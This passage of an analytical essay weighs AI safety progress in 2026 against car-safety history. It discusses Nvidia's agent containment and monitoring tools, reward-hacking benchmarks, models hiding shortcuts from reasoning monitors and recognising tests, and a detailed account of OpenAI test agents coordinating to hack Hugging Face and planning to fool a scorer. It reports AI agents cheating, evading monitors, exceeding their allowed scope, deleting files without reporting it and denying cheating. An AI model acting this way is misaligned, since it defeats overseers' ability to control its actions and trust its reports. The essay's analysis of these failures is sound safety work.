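| 1921 | 13,000 | 24.1 |
| 1940 | 33,000 | 10.9 |
| 1960 | 36,000 | 5.1 |
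| 1966 | 51,000 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 55,000 | 4.3 |
| 1990 | 45,000 | 2.1 |
| 2010 | 33,000 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 41,000 | 1.3 |

The US traffic death rate fell by almost four-fifths between 1921 and 1960, and people who trust industry can point to that fall because it came before federal regulation. In 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set binding safety standards for new cars. The rate then fell by about another three-quarters between 1966 and 2023, which people who trust regulation can point to.

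Neither reading is quite right. Much of the early improvement came from better roads, traffic signals, driver licensing and medical care, many of them supplied by governments. The rate had also stopped falling by the early 1960s and was rising again when Congress acted.

Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety agency, tried to isolate the effect of the vehicles themselves. In 2015 he estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The number saved each year rose from 115 in 1960 to more than 27,000 in 2012. He counted equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily as well as equipment the law required, so his total doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone. The total may also be too high if safety equipment leads to more crashes. The economist Sam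 Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drive more dangerously, and comparing who survives crashes with and without a device would miss any extra crashes this caused.

Carmakers added some safety features unprompted. Ford sold padded dashboards and optional seat belts in 1956. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent. In 1995, Mercedes-Benz was selling cars with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. American regulators did not require it on all new cars until the 2012 model year.

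But carmakers often left working safety devices out of most of their cars until the law required them. General Motors sold some cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped. The industry fought a requirement for years, and airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. Installing a device wasn't always enough either. In the early 1980s, only about one American in seven wore a seat belt. States then began to fine people who didn't, and by 2012, 86% wore one.

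The history suggests that AI can become much safer if developers, governments and users all work at it for decades. It gives little support for leaving the job to developers alone. It also shows that many people can die while society learns from actual harm, since cars had killed about 1.5 million Americans by the time Congress passed the 1966 law.

The comparison with car safety works best for AI failures that are local and repeatable. An agent that deletes the wrong file does limited damage, and many users will report the same fault. Engineers can find the cause, change the system and check whether the reports become rarer. Car safety improved in the same way, because investigators could study tens of thousands of similar deaths a year.

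Trial and error works badly for a failure that might not be recoverable, such as losing control of a system that can copy itself and resist being switched off. Bostrom's objection applies to such failures. Copies of an AI model also share their flaws and can act at the same moment, whereas faulty car brakes cause crashes one at a time, which leaves the maker time for a recall. An agent optimising for a goal may well look for gaps in its safeguards, which a car doesn't do.

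Even for ordinary failures, the total can rise while the rate falls. Between 1921 and 1972, US road deaths per mile driven fell by 82%, but the number of deaths quadrupled because Americans drove about 23 times as far. If AI agents' failures per task fell by 80% while the number of tasks grew tenfold, total failures would double.

### Products that contain agents

Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, rather than asking people to wait decades for improvements. The platform isolates agents and monitors them from outside.

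The isolation comes from OpenShell, open-source software that runs an agent in a closed environment and restricts its access to files, tools, networks and credentials. Nvidia said an earlier version denied every permission by default, let the operator grant particular ones, and kept a full record of the agent's activity. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said developers can check that an agent has "enough authority to do its job and no more".

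Sentry monitors agents from a separate chip, so an agent that broke out of its software environment would still be monitored. Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Another Nvidia manager, Ali Golshan, said the tools can also detect an agent that creates several sub-agents to get around a block (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia releases AI safety software*).

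Nvidia argued in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including permissions, logs and evaluation. This approach is sensible because it doesn't rely on the model to behave well. An operator who can't tell whether a model is aligned can still limit its access.

Nellis wrote that Nvidia also said the tools *would* have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face. Boitano himself said, more cautiously, that "from what we know", the platform "could have stopped the breach" if frontier laboratories had been using it early on when they evaluated models. His claim depends on how much Nvidia knows about the incident and on whether OpenAI would have installed the platform and configured it well.

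To check the claim, someone other than Nvidia would have to rebuild the test that went wrong, with the same models and tasks, and run it many times with and without the platform. The runs without it would measure how often the agents escape, which might not be every time. If they escaped in only one run in a hundred, a single run with the platform and no escape would be almost no evidence that the platform works.

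Testers would need about 300 independent runs without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the platform fails in less than 1% of runs. If it fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% failure rate and 300 runs, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Testers should also try agents that deliberately look for a way out, since those may find weaknesses that the original agents didn't.

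The testers would also have to publish the permissions they gave the agent. An agent usually needs some access to do its work, such as permission to download software, and it can use that access to escape. A platform could pass the test only because the testers knew how the real attack worked and had blocked the access it relied on.

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, raised this difficulty when the Associated Press asked him about the launch. He called the platform a "step in the right direction", as Chan and D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in a later version of the *Nvidia unveils security platform* story. But he said traditional security methods still can't answer some questions, including what a good policy for configuring the system would be. Nvidia followed the launch with a blueprint that combines the hardware and software for businesses.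 *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the blueprint in October, but Fernandes thinks nobody knows how to choose those boundaries well.

Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint was more supportive, telling Alspach (2026), in *Nvidia Has The Right Idea On Advancing AI Agent Security*, that the industry needs more of what Nvidia is doing and won't solve the problem by assigning blame. But he thought most businesses aren't running AI on Nvidia's systems in a way that would let them use the technology, and that "it might be a long time before they are".

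Trend Micro, which sells security products of its own, had earlier reviewed OpenShell together with NemoClaw, an Nvidia package that runs an always-on AI assistant inside it. *What OpenShell Gets Right, What NemoClaw Still Can't Fix* judged the isolation sound but found that the tools didn't settle when one agent should trust another. It also found no defence against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored notes that causes harm much later. Nvidia's later tools for detecting sub-agents may answer part of the first criticism. Memory poisoning is harder to address through isolation, because a poisoned agent may do its damage using permissions it legitimately has.

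Whether laboratories will use such products is a separate problem. According to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), security specialists said in August that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, but they were surprised that the laboratories lacked the internal controls to see it in real time. That helps Huang's argument, since it suggests that known methods could have prevented some of these failures. It also means that well-funded companies had these methods and didn't use them. Nvidia said more than 100 organisations were using its platform at launch. Its partners included Anthropic and SpaceX, but OpenAI, Google and Meta weren't on the list, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026).

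Containment also gets harder as agents become more useful. A laboratory can cut a test agent off from the internet, but a company that wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers has to connect it to them. And containment cannot establish that an agent's work is honest, which matters a great deal if that work is research on how to align the next model.

### Letting AI solve alignment

OpenAI announced the best-known plan of this kind in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever said that people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. They proposed a four-year plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a very large amount of computing power to work out how to align more capable systems.

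The plan had three steps. The team would first develop training methods in which AI helps people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, an approach known as scalable oversight. It would then check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and examining the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether its methods detected them.

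One of the team's experiments shows how researchers can study this problem before superhuman systems exist. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors. The weak model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those labels. They wanted to know whether the strong model would copy the mistakes or do better than its teacher. They measured the result like this:

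performance gap recovered = (strong model trained by weak − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 90% when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak model, it has recovered half the gap. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 often recovered about half the gap when a model around the level of GPT-2 supervised it. It recovered far less when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to alignment. The experiment suggests that a supervisor needn't be as capable as the system it trains. But the weak model's mistakes were unintentional, and nothing in the set-up gave the strong model a reason to deceive it.

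OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, but companies kept pursuing the idea. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the work. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies partly on AI systems that help people criticise other systems' answers. In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, whose work would not be limited to alignment. Less ambitious forms of the idea are already routine. Since 2022, for example, Anthropic has trained models partly on feedback from another AI that applies written principles.

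The obvious objection to using AI for alignment research is that the AI must itself be trustworthy. If people can already trust it to do this research, they have solved the alignment problem for that AI. Otherwise, they have to check its work, even though they wanted its help because the work was too difficult for them. A misaligned AI could leave a flaw in the next model's training, and a merely careless one could produce a convincing but unsound argument.

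Leike has answered that judging research is usually easier than producing it, just as a person who could never find a proof can sometimes follow one. The first helper also only needs to be about as capable as a human researcher, which should make it easier to supervise than a superintelligence. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, have developed a related approach called AI control. They assume that the strong model may be hostile and use a weaker, trusted model to check its output.

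The plan to use AI for alignment research looks reasonable for experimental work but much weaker for conceptual work, and nobody knows how much of alignment belongs to each. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), thought experimental work would be easier to evaluate. People can test an AI's method for finding hidden flaws in models by planting flaws and seeing whether the method finds them. They have no equivalent test for an AI's argument that a system will stay aligned once it is far more capable than anyone watching it.

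An AI that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too. If capability work takes about 80% of most laboratories' effort, as Huang estimated, making all their research ten times as fast would still leave capability work with four times the effort of everything else. Such an AI would give alignment a chance to catch up only if companies used it mainly for alignment or, as Amodei proposes, slowed capability work down.

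### What developers and testers measured in late 2026

Several measurements from October to December 2026 bear on these arguments. Most concern reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what its designer wanted.

Google reported a result that is awkward for anyone who hopes to supervise AI by reading its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search that text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October, describes a training run in which Google's penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

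Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have reported a great success. Google's figures show that a measure meant to reduce a fault can make it harder to see. The figures come from one accidental run, and they don't show that the model meant to hide anything, since training can remove incriminating words without making a model want to deceive. But the effect probably wasn't a fluke, because Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately produced a similar one in 2025. Google noticed the error and uses it to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That counts in the engineers' favour, though the failure they learned from did no lasting harm.

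OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in November were mixed. The company wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced those omissions, which is the kind of quick repair one would expect from the car comparison.

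*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes less reassuring findings from the system card. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. One method of supervision therefore became less reliable in a newer, more capable model, which is the opposite of what the argument from maturity would predict. These findings don't show that the model evades monitors in ordinary use, and they are little evidence about a system like Sentry, which watches what agents do.

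The widest comparison came from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward-hacking test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios each, across 11 environments, and repeats every variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

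| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places in a ranking of how rarely AI agents cheat. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, which suggests that Nvidia, the company that promotes containment most strongly, also makes models that need it.

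These differences are the best evidence in this group for the engineering view. A fault that appears in more than half of one model's runs and in fewer than one in a hundred of another's can't be an unavoidable property of the technology. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon did far better than its Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the two are different kinds of product, so the before-and-after comparison may not be fair.

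At a rate of 0.8%, a million tasks with similar temptations would produce 8,000 cases of cheating. Most would be trivial, but reward hacking can occasionally be serious, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to a test. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) repeats the argument that cheating on small tasks predicts worse behaviour on important ones. Anthropic found some support for this in August, when models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan's test measures only the small-scale cheating.

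The model with the lowest rate also showed more signs of recognising tests. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate in ordinary use would be higher than 0.8%, but nobody has published a figure for how much higher. Car regulators faced a cruder form of this problem in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare how often models cheat in records of real work with how often they cheat in tests.

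Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes its results more useful than most. However, its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, in 2024. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason for another organisation to repeat the test.

Earlier in the year, in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported much more cheating among five frontier models it had given cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). That is a poor sign for any plan that relies on asking AI systems whether they did their research honestly.

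In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested a simple remedy, telling models not to cheat. He gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions, and the strictest set reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted to different methods. A rule that blocked the most common shortcut left the others open, and choosing permissions for a contained agent presents the same difficulty.

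The figures of 33.0% in July and 0.8% in December are based on different tasks, models and definitions, so they are not evidence of a 98% fall. To show progress, a tester would have to run the same private test on each new generation of models.

### When a safety score measures capability

Even a consistent test can be misleading, since a model may score better on a "safety" benchmark simply because it knows more or reasons better. A developer that presents the higher score as the result of safety work is safetywashing, intentionally or not.

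In Gray Swan's file-deletion scenario, an agent might delete another team's file because it is indifferent to the damage, or because it failed to work out that the file was in use. In the second case, making the agent more capable would improve its score without changing what it pursues.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score and checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Some followed it very closely. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. On others, such as a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the more capable models were more dangerous.

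One way to separate the two effects is to treat a safety score as having a part that capability predicts and a part that it doesn't:

*S* = *a* + *bC* + *r*

Here *S* is the safety score, *C* is the capability score, and *a* and *b* come from fitting a line to earlier models. The remainder, *r*, is how much safer or less safe a model is than expected for its capability. Suppose earlier models gained 0.8 safety points for every capability point. A new model with 10 more capability points should then gain 8 safety points with no special effort. If its developer announces a gain of 9, only 1 of those points could be due to safety work.

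The calculation can be unfair to developers. Some safety research also makes models more useful, and subtracting every improvement that comes with capability removes the credit for it. Users also benefit when an agent deletes fewer of their files, whatever the reason. But it is a mistake to treat the higher score as evidence about dangers that grow with capability, such as evading supervision.

Cheating can distort capability scores too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the test. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average under the ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A tester who used 41.5% as *C* would overestimate what the models could do, and so misjudge how much of their safety score was due to capability.

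The ability to recognise a safety test is the capability most likely to spoil the result. A model that gets better at this can score higher while its behaviour outside the test stays the same or gets worse, and fitting a line to earlier models' results won't show whether that has happened. Developers can avoid part of this confusion by training two copies of the same model, one with a new safety method and one without, and publishing both results. Because the copies start with the same capabilities, a difference between them is much better evidence that the method had an effect than an improvement over earlier models would be.

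## Testing warnings from the companies that build the models

Amodei doesn't dispute that engineers can make AI safe, but he doubts they will do so in time at the industry's present speed. Since September 2026 he has asked his competitors to slow down. His warning, like Huang's reassurance, combines measurements with claims about things nobody can yet measure.

### Amodei's argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for the change. One is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly through recursive self-improvement. The other is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He combines them roughly like this:

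1. Agents have already worked together to attack systems that nobody asked them to attack.
2. They did little damage, but a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have done a catastrophic amount.
3. Capability is rising so fast that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Slowing capability work would give developers time to reduce the misalignment first.

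In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had already asked laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest training runs for six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

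Amodei is right about some of the research, since nobody could have studied in 2023 how agents recruit one another to cheat. But extra time is useful for more than research. Amodei himself says that slowing down now would allow more public deliberation. Companies could also have spent 2023 building better monitoring and incident reporting, which OpenAI turned out to need.

The September essay also goes well beyond what Amodei wanted in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wanted limited rules while the world found out whether the evidence supported stronger ones. Much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September he thought he had such evidence. The incident is concrete, but whether the danger is imminent depends on a forecast.

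### What happened at Hugging Face

Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarised the company's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay them for this work.

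OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another through a shared internal system, and used it as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

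The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and took login credentials. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Amodei agrees that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

The attack was also useless to the agents. Most already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly assumed the scoring system would check how they had got them.

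OpenAI was slow to notice. A team there had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm.

The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI said one of the agents' main motives was to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The second motive is more worrying, because an agent that only wants an answer can stop once it has one. The agents also went ahead even though they recognised that their actions were out of scope and unethical. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents that planned to falsify their records wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not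 people.

Amodei's description of the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves is too dramatic. Some agents did risk failing their own tasks to help the others, but the agents who recruited them looked for ones with little budget left and told at least one that it had no score to lose. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board.

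Outsiders still have an incomplete picture. Wijk and colleagues focused on one week and did not examine the earlier episodes in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact their text, although they reported that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

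### What the other chief executives agreed to

Altman responded on the day of Amodei's essay, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give outside evaluators access too. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Musk as writing "Dario is right". Hassabis backed the idea the same day. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described three chief executives calling for a global slowdown, a stronger claim than Musk's three words support. In the remarks Berkowitz quoted, neither Altman nor Musk said how much slower the industry should go.

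On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each added detail. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. He still opposed stopping or pausing development and wanted legislation instead. He called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

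Amodei's view makes any single probability of catastrophe hard to interpret. Suppose the risk is 1% if every leading developer is careful and 20% if some are not, and there is a 50% chance that all of them are careful. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20%, or 10.5%. Amodei could truthfully say that the risk is small if development is careful, even though the overall risk to the public is about ten times higher.

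OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

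To measure progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gives the right word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

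Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation, but it is an odd way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models, which were plainly not superintelligent, were better than people at predicting the next word. Perplexity also misses much of what made the events of July dangerous. After its own investigation, OpenAI blamed agents that used very large amounts of reasoning effort and pooled their discoveries, which made them far more capable together than any one of them was alone. Neither the extra reasoning nor the pooling changes the perplexity of the underlying model.

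OpenAI seems to recognise that perplexity isn't enough, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin noted that the memo doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, which doesn't yet rule out any particular model, but it is harsh on the principle, because a limit that rises over time can still bind a developer in the meantime.

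The memo may also hide a disagreement between Altman and Brockman. Twelve days earlier, Altman had told The New York Times that they both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

### Warnings from staff

Employees had given warnings before their chief executives did. In July, according to Constantin, 1,134 staff from laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described it as a call to *prepare* to pace the development of frontier AI, should that become necessary. Signing it therefore shows that someone wanted the option of slowing down, but doesn't show that they thought it was already time to do so.

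In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Berkowitz thought the resignation did more than anything else that week to bring the safety debate to the public. Giving up a job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, and it is good evidence that the researcher was sincere. It is much weaker evidence of how great the danger is, because thousands of colleagues with similar access stayed.

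The November reporting that VandeHei and Allen cited is harder to weigh, because it gives no count of the "many" employees who thought their companies' strongest models unsafe to release, and it describes their beliefs rather than test results. But the claim that the companies hold back stronger models is well founded, and a model can do harm without being released. OpenAI never meant to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

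Insiders also have a decent record of estimating how much AI is speeding up AI research, a question outsiders have since examined. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's estimate in September was at least 1.5. When METR investigated, it estimated about 2, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR relied on Anthropic's data, though, so its estimate isn't fully independent of Anthropic's.

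### How fast is AI improving?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long.

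In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon had been about an hour.

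Those are measurements, and projecting them forward requires an assumption. If horizons keep doubling every *d* months, then after *t* months:

horizon = 27 hours × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Amodei's window for the swarm runs from March to September 2027. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would be about 55 hours in March and 175 hours, or more than four working weeks, in September. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would be about 39 hours in March and 71 in September. The data don't guarantee either path, and neither would show that AI could take over the internet.

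METR's time horizons are less certain than the rate at which they are growing. In its January update, METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn a horizon of 27 hours into 12 or 62.

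The same proportional increase in AI time horizons can also be easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons therefore meant less than it seemed to, although this doesn't affect comparisons among the longer tasks that matter now.

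AI remains weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness is a reason to doubt that full recursive self-improvement is close, because choosing which research to pursue takes judgement. It is much less reassuring about a rogue swarm, because AI improves fastest on tasks like hacking, where an agent can check for itself whether it has broken into a computer, and lags on conceptual alignment research.

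METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined Anthropic's internal data, gives some outside support to Amodei's claim about a recent speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change. The word "drastically" would fit a factor of 3 but not 1.3.

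Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The acceleration becomes clear only after adding internal models, which outsiders can't test.

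Data from other companies seem to suggest the opposite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. It used a stricter standard, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. One projection for September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

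Naam argues convincingly that a benchmark horizon doesn't describe ordinary work, which is messier than a test. But his comparison depends on converting one capability score into another, and he had no equivalent data from Anthropic. His figures are also compatible with METR's estimate, because a company could double its rate of progress by having AI do enormous numbers of short tasks while people handle the long ones. Such a company would be much further from full recursive self-improvement than the speed-up alone suggests.

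### Which forecasts can be scored

Some of the predictions in this debate have fallen due, or nearly so.

| Forecast | Who made it | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei, March 2025 | By September 2025 | True at Anthropic by January 2026 |
| Best time horizon of about 24 hours | Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November, on new tasks |
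| AI speeds up AI progress by 1.15–1.3 times | Greenblatt | End of 2026 | METR estimates about 2 times at Anthropic |
| Powerful AI possibly 1–2 years away | Amodei, January 2026 | January 2027 to January 2028 | Not due |
| A rogue swarm able to take over the internet | Amodei, September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Not due |
| Claude leads Anthropic's internal research, then nearly automates it | Benjamin Todd, 2026 | Mid-2027, then end of 2027 | Not due |

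Amodei's coding forecast set too early a date and applied too broadly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, but this was four months after his deadline and at one unusually enthusiastic company. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei claimed only that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies. Fortune (2026) judged that he had been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive but less accurate about their effects. That record is a reason to take his forecast of a swarm's abilities more seriously than his forecast of the damage.

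In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a middle estimate of 24 hours and a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40, as she recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original estimate. METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but her January forecast seems to have been better than she feared.

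Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could arrive within two years is as hard to refute as the one about the swarm, because both are only about what "could" happen. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies. *The Adolescence of Technology* acknowledged that such a system could also be considerably further off. Fortune left out that qualification and reported that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive" within two years.

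Evaluators could test the swarm forecast without waiting for a disaster. They could build a closed network of simulated computers with realistic defences, release a large group of agents into it, and measure how much of the network the agents captured and kept. Repeating the test in March and September 2027 would show whether agents had developed this capability, but not whether they would use it without being asked.

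### Too much from one incident?

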